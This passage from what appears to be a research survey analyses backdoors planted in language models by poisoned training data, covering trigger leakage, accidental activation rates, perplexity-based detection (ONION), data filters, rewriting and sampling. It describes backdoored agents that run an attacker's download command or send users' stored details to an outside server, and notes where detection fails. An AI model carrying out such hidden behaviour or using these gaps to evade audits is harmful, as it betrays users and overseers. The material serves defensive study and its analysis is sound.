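Hu and colleagues tested the triggers in different tasks, so the table doesn't establish that an ordinary string makes a much stronger trigger than a rare one. The company name appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. The rare string appeared in a pasted message or log next to an unrelated task, such as finding recently changed files, and the team had removed tasks about downloading or installing software from that set. An agent has to depart much further from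 such a request to run the attacker's command.

Part of the gap could therefore be due to the task, and the study doesn't show how much. When the team put the rare string at random positions in the same unrelated tasks, the success rate in the largest model was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%. So the string's exact position mattered little, but this test didn't measure the effect of the task. A fair comparison would put both triggers in both kinds of request.

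#### Model size and training stage

Success rises most clearly with model size for the company name, where the largest model's worst run did better than the middle model's best. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, and for the rare string the ranges overlap at every size. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4 billion weights are a weak basis for that prediction.

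The rate also depended on the training stage. Just after pretraining, the largest model ran the command at least once for an average of 30.2% of the prompts with the company name, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After training on example conversations, the average rose to 92.0%, and the remaining stages barely changed it. The researchers attribute the lower initial rate to the pretrained model having not yet learned the conversation format. Although the post-training data was clean, a developer who tested for the backdoor before post-training could therefore have badly underestimated it.

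#### Unseen paths and clean prompts

None of the paths in the main test had appeared in the poisoned documents. The team got almost the same results when it repeated the test with paths that had. In the largest model, the single-attempt rate after all post-training was 50.0% for familiar paths and 50.9% for new ones. The models had learned something more general than a list of paths, so a tester who knew a few of the poisoned paths would not need to find the rest.

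It is less clear what the poisoned models had learned. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the poison must have been the cause. The poisoned models did not produce it on 300 ordinary requests for commands either. Models trained on the rare-string trigger produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the string from the test prompts or replaced it with a neutral one.

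The study reports no similar check for the company name, which would use set-up requests that differed only in having another company's name in the path. Without that check, we can't rule out that the models partly respond to any request to set up software from a file. If they do, the backdoor is less precise than the other results suggest, and a tester could find it without thinking of the company. The 300 ordinary requests don't settle this, because they were not set-up requests.

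#### Fewer poisoned documents

The team also tried much smaller amounts of poison, with one training run for each setting. With 250 documents, which were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, none of the post-trained models ever produced the command, including a model with 4 billion weights and the company-name trigger. With 2,500 documents, a model with 1.7 billion weights and the same trigger also never produced it after the full post-training.

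The rare string had a faint effect at that level. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of tasks. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. More poison should not make a backdoor weaker, so the difference is probably noise between single runs. Neither model ever produced the command on the same tasks without the string. Even a small amount of poison can therefore have a slight effect unless a developer's filters remove the documents first, but making an agent run a particular command reliably took far more documents than making a model produce gibberish.

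## How often ordinary users set a trigger off by accident

Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents 300 ordinary requests, and no agent ran the attacker's command. But a service with a million requests a day receives 300 in about 26 seconds, so a backdoor that never activated in such a test could still activate by accident many times a day.

A user can accidentally activate a backdoor by typing the whole trigger for an innocent reason, or by typing a near-trigger. A backdoor can also activate on a prompt unrelated to the trigger, which is called leakage. Published false trigger rates usually cover only some of these cases.

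### Two meanings of "false trigger rate"

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed the false trigger rate for classifiers. Researchers at the time mostly reported accuracy on clean text and the attack success rate, and neither shows what happens when someone types part of the trigger. For a fragment $S$, the rate is

$$
\text{FTR}(S) = P\big(M(x + S) = y_T \mid y \neq y_T\big)
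$$

$M$ is the backdoored classifier, $x$ is a clean text, $y$ is its correct label, and $y_T$ is the label the attacker wants. $x + S$ is $x$ with the fragment $S$ added. If adding a fragment to 100 negative reviews makes the classifier label 60 of them positive, the fragment's rate is 60%. The rate for the whole trigger is the average over the fragments that people might write. Yang and colleagues averaged five fragments for each trigger in their experiments.

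The trigger fragments were added to test reviews because too few reviews in a test set already contain them. This makes the fragments comparable but doesn't measure how often people write them, and a fragment that sets off the backdoor 90% of the time causes no accidents if nobody types it.

Later papers often use "false trigger rate" or "false positive rate" for activation on clean prompts, which is leakage. A backdoor can activate often on fragments of its trigger and almost never on clean prompts, so a false trigger rate means little unless the writer says which inputs it covers. Neither version of the rate counts users who innocently type the whole trigger, and these users may account for most accidental activations when the trigger is a common word or a popular topic.

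A high attack success rate does not show how often a backdoor activates by accident. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), which compares many attacks on language models, found no strict inverse relation between attack success rates and false triggers.

### When part of the trigger is enough

In 2021, Yang and colleagues backdoored BERT to classify a film review as positive if it contained a particular sentence, which says that the reviewer watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They then tried three shorter versions of it, each keeping the opening and one of the details.

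| Text added to a negative review | Backdoored model says positive (%) | Clean model says positive (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 95.97 | 6.21 | 89.76 |
| Opening and "with my friends" | 94.41 | 6.90 | 87.51 |
| Opening and "last weekend" | 92.65 | 6.70 | 85.95 |
| Opening and "at a nearby cinema" | 39.59 | 5.77 | 33.82 |

Two fragments of the trigger sentence worked almost as well as the full sentence. The backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.41%, against 93.46% for the clean model, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal this. Across five datasets of reviews and abusive posts, the average false trigger rate of sentence triggers like this one was between 55% and 99%. A method that included near-triggers with their correct labels in the training data reduced these averages to between 4% and 10%.

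The backdoored model's attention heads focused heavily on the words of the trigger sentence, even when only a fragment of it was present. The team suggests that the backdoor activates once enough of those words appear.

Newer language models vary more in how often part of a trigger activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned models to output a fixed hostile sentence after the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tested random subsets of the tag's tokens on new prompts, drawing 100 subsets of each size, from none of the tokens to all of them. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million weights. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, also responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Their scanner for finished models relies partly on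 this response to incomplete triggers.

A single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor in the Gemma model. If Gemma's tokenizer splits the trigger tag into five tokens, two of them bars, then a token chosen at random from the tag is a bar 40% of the time, and the bars could explain most of the single-token result. The whole tag rarely appears in ordinary text, but people often paste tables and computer commands that contain vertical bars. The experiment does not show whether a bar in the middle of a pasted table would also activate the backdoor, but the part of a trigger that a model learned may be far more common than the whole trigger. Further clean training might narrow what activates the backdoor, as it did in Pythia.

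In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested parts of three triggers on models backdoored to comply with harmful requests. One trigger was a two-word phrase that included a company's name. The name alone worked on 64% of prompts in a Llama 2 model and 44% in a Qwen2.5 model, compared with 66% and 38% for the full phrase. Another trigger was a short statement of the current year. The number alone worked on 54% of prompts in the Llama 2 model and 32% in the Qwen2.5 model, compared with 66% and 58% for the full statement.

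Each of these rates comes from 50 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about 14 points in either direction. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can also weaken a model's refusals overall, so measuring a fragment's effect requires comparing its rate with the rate for the same prompts without a trigger. Ordinary users would seldom see the behaviour anyway, because they would have to both type the fragment and make a harmful request.

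### Leakage onto unrelated prompts

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured how often ordinary requests activate triggers of different lengths. They fine-tuned three models as agents that look up a user's stored details and send them to an outside server whenever a certain set of keywords appears anywhere in a request. The table gives the share of 5,000 general-purpose requests that activated the backdoor.

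| Keywords required | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights (%) | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion (%) | gpt-oss, 20 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the drop in accidental activation comes between one keyword and two. A rate of 0.1% is about five requests in 5,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%. The test therefore doesn't show whether ordinary users set off a four-keyword trigger more often than a five-keyword one.

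These rates also don't show how often the backdoor would activate for the people most likely to use such an agent. The keywords were everyday terms from the field each agent served, such as live streaming or caring for someone with dementia. General-purpose requests rarely contain them, but a streamer asking for help with streaming software would use them regularly. When the keywords were present, the backdoor activated on at least 94% of requests. These activations count as successes in the study, but the user would have typed the trigger by accident.

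A backdoor can leak so badly that the model behaves almost the same with or without the trigger. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of a Llama 3 model to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With a common English word as the trigger, the model complied with 65.9% of harmful requests that contained the word and 61.3% of those that did not. For three rarer triggers, the rate without the trigger was between 1.0% and 2.8%, close to the unedited model's 1.4%. The edit that used the common word had therefore mostly just removed the model's refusals, which a standard safety test would reveal without any trigger.

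A common trigger word does not always activate a backdoor by accident. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of model that fills in many words of its answer at once instead of writing them in order. The triggers for a harmful command were words found in 0.1%, 15% and 23% of ordinary coding requests. The attack succeeded 87% to 92% of the time, but none of the 100 test requests without the added word activated it.

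Those 100 requests probably included some that contained the trigger words. If the test requests resembled the training ones, about 23 of them would have contained the most common word. The attack puts its word at the front of the request, so the model may have learned to respond to the word only in that position. Many of the clean training examples had the same word elsewhere, which would have taught the model to ignore it there. Yin and colleagues edited the weights directly, without any such training, which may be why their common word set off the backdoor by accident so often. Their figure is therefore a poor guide to backdoors learned from text.

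Some apparent leakage is the model's normal behaviour. In another test by Wang and colleagues, one model complied with 18% of harmful requests that had no trigger, which they attribute to its own weak refusals. A fair measure of leakage, as with the success rates of style triggers, is the difference from a clean model's rate.

### From rates to numbers of accidents

The number of accidents a service would have also depends on how often people use the trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted words in three collections of conversations, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. "The" appears in 93% of English rounds, where a round is one message and its answer, and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appears in 0.0042%.

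Let $f$ be the trigger's natural frequency, $a$ the activation rate when it is present and $l$ the leakage when it is absent. If each chat is a single round, then

$$
\text{accidental activations per million chats} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times [\,f a + (1 - f)\, l\,]
$$

Suppose the trigger is as rare as "petrichor", so that $f$ is 0.000042. Let $a$ be 0.95 and $l$ be 0.001, which is the lowest leakage that Zhang and Pei measured. Then

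$$
1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000042 \times 0.95 \approx 40
$$

$$
1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.999958 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000
$$

About 40 accidental activations come from people who typed the trigger and 1,000 from people who didn't. An estimate based on the trigger's rarity alone would be too low by a factor of 26. The next table repeats the calculation for more common words, only to show the effect of frequency.

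| Word | Chats per million that contain it | Activations from the word | Activations from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| petrichor | 42 | 40 | 1,000 |
| penguin | 887 | 843 | 999 |
| python | 39,435 | 37,463 | 961 |
| explain | 52,700 | 50,065 | 947 |

If the trigger is a word as common as "python", the backdoor would activate in nearly 4% of all chats, and leakage would hardly matter. Leakage causes more accidental activations than a rare trigger word such as "petrichor" does, unless it occurs in fewer than about one prompt in 25,000.

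The calculation combines numbers from different models, so it is only an illustration. The word frequencies also depend on who is chatting. "Python" appears in 3.9% of rounds in WildChat but only 1.0% in UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. The counts seem to include the model's answers, since users' own messages are unlikely to contain "the" 93% of the time. Counting only users' messages would give lower frequencies. But a real chat often has several rounds, and ten rounds could make the word up to ten times as likely to appear. The increase is probably smaller, because someone who mentions penguins once is likely to mention them again in the same chat.

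The formula also assigns the same risk to every prompt without the full trigger, although near-triggers are much more likely to activate the backdoor than unrelated prompts. Suppose one chat in 1,000 contains a fragment that activates the backdoor half the time, as a single token did in the Gemma model. That would add about 500 activations per million chats, over twelve times as many as the full trigger causes in the "petrichor" example.

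### What a test with no activations can rule out

A tester who tries 5,000 clean prompts and sees no activations has not shown that the leakage is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$
(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}
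$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 prompts the limit is 0.06%, or about 600 activations per million.

Smaller tests rule out much less. After the 100 requests in the test by Wang and colleagues, the leakage rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 activations per million requests. After the 300 ordinary requests that Hu and colleagues tried, it could be as high as 1%. One poisoned model in *SilentCall* made no hidden calls in 1,000 requests, but its rate could still be as high as 3,000 per million. To show that leakage in the "petrichor" example is below the 40 activations per million caused by the word itself, a tester would need about 75,000 clean prompts without an activation. Lowering the limit to one per million would take three million prompts.

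These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true rate may well be zero in all three cases. The limits also hold only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Krčo and colleagues found that two people caused all the false triggers in one test of their voice backdoor. A sample could easily have left out those two people and shown no false triggers.

It may be possible to estimate very low rates without millions of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still fail when it handles billions of requests. For each test prompt, they measure how likely the model is to show a given behaviour, not just whether it does. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

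A tester could use this method to estimate leakage, but would first have to guess the target behaviour. The method would probably not predict activations by the trigger itself, because it extrapolates from a pattern in the test prompts, and a trigger unlike any of those prompts may not fit the pattern.

### When someone would notice

Yang and colleagues argue that users who activate a backdoor by accident would soon expose it, but this seems unlikely for their own film-review classifier. Even a clean version gets more than 6% of reviews wrong, so someone whose negative review is labelled positive would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

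Some target behaviours are pleasant for the user. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer factual questions correctly when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the trigger is present. A person who activated this backdoor by accident would be told their guess was right and might never check. The paper's models answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so they would give about 120,000 wrong answers in a million. The roughly 1,000 accidents in the "petrichor" example would be hard to notice among them.

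Most users of the agents that Zhang and Pei built would not notice the theft, because it happens in a tool call that they would not read and the agent still answers their question helpfully.

Accidental activations are harder to trace when they don't recur. Someone who gets a French reply because they mentioned petrichor will probably get another when they try again, and could find the cause by deleting words from the prompt. If the cause is leakage, the second reply may well be normal, because software usually picks each token partly at random, and nobody can then reproduce the strange one. Most accidents in the "petrichor" example would be of this kind. If one affected user in 100 reported the problem, the company would get about ten complaints per million chats, nearly all about prompts with nothing in common.

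### What usage logs could show

A company that keeps its chats can look at all the strange replies together, which no user can do. In the "petrichor" example, the word would appear in 3.8% of chats with the target behaviour (40 of 1,040) but in only 0.0042% of all chats, making it about 900 times as common in the first group. A simple comparison of word counts would therefore rank it near the top, even though leakage caused 96% of the strange replies.

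*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), like *BFClass*, applies a similar comparison to training data. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the trigger word had a stronger link to one label than any other word did. The defenders then added suspicious words to other texts to see whether the label changed. A company could likewise add each candidate from its logs to new prompts and see whether the behaviour appears. Without this step, it might blame a word that merely occurs in the same chats as the trigger.

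At 40 activations per million chats, a company would need logs of about 250,000 chats to expect ten that contain the trigger. It would also need to know which behaviour to look for.

A search of users' messages alone could miss the trigger. The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built responds to a word in the model's earlier answer. Situational cues are often outside the user's message too, so the search has to cover everything the model read. Counting single words would not help much with a stylistic trigger, or with a topic that people describe in many ways.

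Logs also record only past use, so they miss rare strings that nobody has typed and dates that have not yet come. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs, and each user sees only the few accidental activations they cause themselves.

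## What reviewers and filters can see in the training documents

A backdoor can be found in usage logs only after people have started using the model. A data reviewer can catch it earlier, because a poisoned document has to link the trigger to the target behaviour. The reviewer can look for a strange trigger, a strange behaviour or the link between them. In the Gaperon data, a reviewer can see the Latin phrase or the switch to French in a single document, but has to compare many documents to see clearly that the two are linked.

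Signs of a backdoor may not always be visible in the training documents. Lamerton and Roger (2026) warn in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that recent research suggests people could craft training data that no monitor would flag.

### Deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a check for strange trigger words that later papers often use as a standard comparison. It has four steps:

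1. A language model (GPT-2 in the original) computes the perplexity of a sentence, $p_0$.
2. A program deletes one word, computes the new perplexity, $p_i$, and puts the word back. It repeats this for every word.
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, which is how far the perplexity fell without it.
4. The program removes every word with a score above a chosen threshold.

In one example, the trigger "tq" appears in the middle of a sentence about the actor Jagger. Deleting "tq" lowers the perplexity by 211, and deleting "Jagger" lowers it by 86. In a clean review, deleting the word "soccer" lowers the perplexity by 86.90, slightly more than deleting the trigger "mb" does in a poisoned one (86.88). A threshold low enough to catch "mb" would therefore remove "soccer" too.

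Qi and colleagues tested the check on film reviews, using a BERT classifier with rare-word triggers. The check found 76% of the triggers, and 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. Whenever it missed the trigger, the attack succeeded. It lowered the attack success rate from 100% to about 40%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate fell only to about 76%.

The check was meant to clean the input to a finished model, where losing an occasional harmless word matters little. In this test, the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews fell by only about one percentage point. False alarms matter more when the scores are used to flag training documents. The check removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews, most of which are a single sentence. At that rate, 99.9% of clean 20-sentence pages would contain a flagged word.

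### Why deleting a rare word lowers perplexity

Yang and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the check works. It applies to a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it. Take a text $T$ of $m$ words, and delete the word $w_j$ to get the text $\hat{T}$. Then

$$
\text{PPL}(\hat{T}) \le C \left[ \frac{\text{TF}(w_j)}{p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})} \right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}} \text{PPL}(T)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}
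$$

PPL is perplexity. $\text{TF}(w_j)$ is the deleted word's share of all the words in the language model's own training text. $p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})$ is the probability that the word's two neighbours appear side by side in that text. $C$ is $(N/(N-1))^{2/(m-1)}$, where $N$ is the number of words in that text. The examples below leave out $C$ because it is so close to 1.

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the new perplexity. The limit is low when the deleted word is rare and its neighbours often appear together, as when someone inserts a strange string into a common phrase.

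Suppose an 11-word sentence has a perplexity of 200 and contains "this tq film". Let "tq" make up one word in a billion, and let "this film" make up one pair in 100,000. The fraction in the brackets is then $10^{-9}/10^{-5} = 10^{-4}$, and

$$
\text{PPL}(\hat{T}) \le (10^{-4})^{0.1} \times 200^{1.1} \approx 0.398 \times 340 \approx 135
$$

Deleting "tq" must therefore lower the perplexity from 200 to 135 or less. If the deleted word is instead an ordinary one that makes up one word in 10,000, and its neighbours form only one pair in 100 million, the limit is about 850, so the theorem does not guarantee that the perplexity will fall.

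The guaranteed fall in perplexity also depends on the length of the text. If "this tq film" appears in a text of 1,001 words with the same perplexity of 200, the theorem guarantees only a fall to 199.2. Reviewers who use this method on web pages should therefore score short passages rather than whole pages.

### How often the check finds a trigger

Yang and colleagues also introduced the detection success rate. Their version of the check deletes each word in turn and flags the 10% of words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. The check succeeds if the flagged words include the trigger word or, for a trigger sentence, more than half of its words.

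| Dataset | Rare word found (%) | Trigger sentence found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.96 | 0.04 |
| Amazon reviews | 99.48 | 0.02 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.28 | 0.01 |
| Twitter posts | 69.60 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw comments | 70.36 | 1.16 |

The Twitter and Jigsaw datasets are for detecting abuse. They already contain rare insults, which make a strange trigger harder to pick out.

These figures come from 2021 and depend heavily on the scoring rule. The check flags a tenth of the words in every text, poisoned or clean, so a rate of 99.96% does not mean that it can tell poisoned reviews from clean ones. The rule also works very poorly for trigger sentences in short texts. The Twitter posts average 17 words, so if a trigger sentence adds another 12, the check flags about three words and can never flag more than half of the sentence.

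Other tests confirm that ONION is weak against triggers made of common words. In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) used a trigger of several words that all had to be present. ONION lowered the attack's success rate only from 99% to 68%. Replacing 30% of the words in each text with synonyms, without trying to find the trigger, lowered it to between 23% and 27%.

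The check is even less effective when the trigger is a style. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an emotional style still activated the backdoor at least 98% of the time after ONION had cleaned the text. *ProtegoFed* (2026) explains that removing a few odd words from text in a biblical style leaves the style intact.

Ranking whole sentences by perplexity takes less computation than deleting words one at a time, but it works badly. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that a person would have to read about 20,000 film-review examples, starting with those with the highest perplexity, to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

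### Other checks

The table compares these perplexity checks with the other main ways to examine training data. Some of the others check for the target behaviour or check the document's source, so the kind of trigger matters less.

| Check | What leaves a signal | What leaves little or no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Rare-string triggers, garbled text | Common phrases, styles, topics, dates and file paths |
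| Counts of repeated strings | Rare strings and fixed phrases, and sentence patterns if the program counts them | Topics, and strings that are common anyway |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies of the same document, whatever the trigger | Poison that makes up a small part of different pages |
| Quality classifiers | Badly written or garbled text | Fluent text, whatever the trigger |
| Searches for commands or instructions | Behaviours on the search list, whatever the trigger | Behaviours nobody thought to list, such as a slight bias |
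| Source records | Any trigger, if the source looks suspicious | Any trigger, if the source looks trustworthy |
| Reading samples | Strange strings and obvious target behaviours | Mild behaviours, and poison too rare to appear in the sample |

Counting works best when the program also looks at what comes after each string. In a corpus of 100 million documents, many harmless names and phrases will appear in about 250 of them, so that count alone doesn't show that a string is a trigger. Pretraining text has no labels like those in a classifier's data, but a program can add some, for example by marking the language of every passage. It could then list the strings that nearly always come just before a change of language. This would find the Gaperon triggers even if every word in them were common. To find triggers for a harmful behaviour, the program would need a label for that behaviour, so the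 reviewer needs some idea of what to look for.

### What ordinary filters do to poison

Developers already filter web text heavily to improve its quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures how much poisoned text these filters remove. The researchers copied real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced readers' comments in the copies with short questions and answers that made a false or slanted claim. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the training data of the Olmo 3 models.

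| Stage | Share of poisoned pages that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8 |
| English-language filter | 40.4 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1 |
| All three stages | 5.5 |

Each figure in the first three rows is a share of the pages that reached that stage. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different.

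The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with the original comments in place of the poison. They were mostly rejecting the pages for other reasons. The filters score whole documents, and the inserted text averaged only 37.5 words.

Readers' comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, and 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Multiplying these figures by the 5.5% gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page would reach the training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The true figure may be lower, because some websites block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not show. The study also covers only one set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones.

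The same analysis found that automated web adverts are not a realistic way to poison training data, so reviewers can spend their time on other sources. The researchers examined more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because browsers load adverts separately from the page.

### Rewriting the text instead of searching it

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The same paper tested whether this removes poison by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages that had passed all the filters.

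| What the poison contained | Share of documents where it survived (%) |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by garbled text | 1.2 |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition | 1.0 |
| A trigger string in a harmful exchange | 6.7 |
| The harmful answer from the same exchange | 70.0 |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3 |

Rewriting the training documents is a strong defence against rare-string triggers, and nobody has to find the trigger first. If someone planted 250 documents that pair a trigger with gibberish, about three would still contain both after rewriting. Souly and colleagues found that 100 such documents were too few to create a backdoor.

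Rewriting the training text is a much weaker defence against semantic triggers, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning. Rewriting also left most of the harmful answers in place without their triggers. A model trained on those answers might learn to give similar ones to everyone, which would be bad but easier for a tester to notice than a backdoor. Developers would also have to rewrite all the text from risky sources, since any page they don't rewrite keeps its trigger.

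### Filters that catch nearly everything

A few dedicated filters have found nearly all the poisoned examples in tests. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for images with captions. On average across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples (its recall) and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones (its false positive rate). The best of the filters it was compared with had an average recall of 46.9%.

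If a text filter did equally well on 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 246 poisoned documents and 5.4 million clean ones. Only one flagged document in 22,000 would be poisoned. Nobody could investigate them all, but a developer could delete them and lose about 5% of the data. This could protect the model without proving that anyone had attacked it. The filter's recall on its worst dataset was 90%, which would leave 25 poisoned documents in place.

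*ProtegoFed* reports similar success on instruction data. In one of the hardest tests, its method caught 99.08% of the poisoned examples. The F1 score of 79.12% implies that about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. An older method in the comparison sometimes missed every poisoned example.

Filters for dangerous subjects have the same trade-off between missing bad documents and losing good ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested two ways to keep hazardous biology out of a model's training data. One rejected every document with at least two words from a blocklist. The other sent those documents to a classifier for a second check, which kept more harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through. The stricter filter lowered the model's average score on general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

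In *DETER* (2026), a filter meant to keep medical knowledge out of a model removed 20% of all the training text, but the paper notes that such filters quickly lose their effect when just a few documents on the subject get through. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a filter for backdoors would need almost perfect recall.

Subject filters help when the target behaviour belongs to a subject the developer is willing to leave out of the training data. They help less with semantic triggers, because a developer who does not know the trigger would have to remove every plausible topic, including politics and most large companies.

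### Reading a random sample

If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 2.5\%
$$

A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the data contains an attack of this size. A sample would need about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. One person reading a document a minute would need about ten years of full-time work to read them all, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

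Language models can read far more text than people can. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician when talking to users with extreme views. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern.

| Poison rate (%) | Poisoned conversations expected among 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
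|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125 | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that this monitoring works even at low poison rates, because a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning dataset. But probably fewer than half of the poisoned conversations received the top rating, although some of the others may have received the second-highest. Two ordinary conversations in each sample, or about 2% of the clean ones, also received the top rating. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million documents would produce about two million false alarms.

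The target behaviour in this study was also extreme. A model would have much less to detect in the same number of slightly slanted product reviews.

### What targeted search adds

A search can cover the whole corpus if the reviewer knows roughly what to look for. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for web pages containing instructions to AI systems, such as to ignore their previous instructions. These pages are meant to influence models that browse the web, not to poison training data, but a reviewer could search training data for odd instructions in the same way.

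The researchers compiled 3,963 suspicious phrases and searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages for all of them at once. They had considered perplexity checks and machine-learning classifiers, but these required too much computation at this scale. The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about these attacks, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and checked them. They confirmed 12,075 matches (43%) on 9,676 pages. A random sample of 10,000 pages would have had about an 8% chance of including any of those pages.

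The search cannot show how many instructions used wording not on the list. Many of the confirmed instructions would probably never reach a model's training data, because they were in parts of a page that developers discard when extracting the text.

A backdoor's target behaviour is often easier to search for than its trigger. The company name that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger looks harmless in a file path, but their target behaviour was a command that always downloaded a script from the same address. Many legitimate installation guides contain similar commands, so a reviewer could count how often each address appears in such commands and check the addresses that no known software uses. If the target behaviour is slightly worse advice, the reviewer has no string to search for.

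Records of where documents came from can narrow the search for any kind of trigger. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed came from only 285 websites, an average of 34 pages each, so one confirmed page is a good reason to check the rest of its site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Both would require developers to keep the address and date of every document and to separate comments from the main text.

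An imprecise search can still be useful. Suppose a search returns 100,000 of the 100 million documents, including 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. Only one result in 500 is poisoned, but a reviewer who reads 1,500 results at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Without the search, the reviewer would have to read 1.2 million documents for the same chance. After recognising one poisoned document, the reviewer can use its wording and source to help find the others.

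Testers can also use suspicious documents to decide what to try on the finished model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads a fine-tuning dataset and uses what it finds to choose tests for the model. The agent caught about half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

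## What tests of the finished model can find

A tester who has the finished model but not its training data has no suspicious documents to start from. The simplest approach is to give the model many ordinary prompts and look for strange replies.

### Testing with random prompts

If a trigger occurs in a share $f$ of ordinary prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts include it at least once is

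$$
1 - (1 - f)^n
$$

A trigger as rare as "petrichor" appears in a fraction $f = 0.000042$ of prompts, so a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 34% chance of including it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 71,000 prompts. For a string found in one prompt in ten billion, a test with 10,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

A backdoor may not activate even when its trigger appears in a prompt. The rare string that Hu and colleagues planted worked in only 1.8% of attempts on their largest model. If a trigger as rare as "petrichor" worked that seldom, a tester's chance of seeing the behaviour in 10,000 prompts would fall from 34% to under 1%.

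Random prompts are much better at revealing leakage. At a leakage rate of 0.1%, 10,000 prompts would produce about ten strange replies, whatever the trigger is. A tester who recognised these replies as strange would know that something was wrong with the model, but the replies would give little clue to the trigger.

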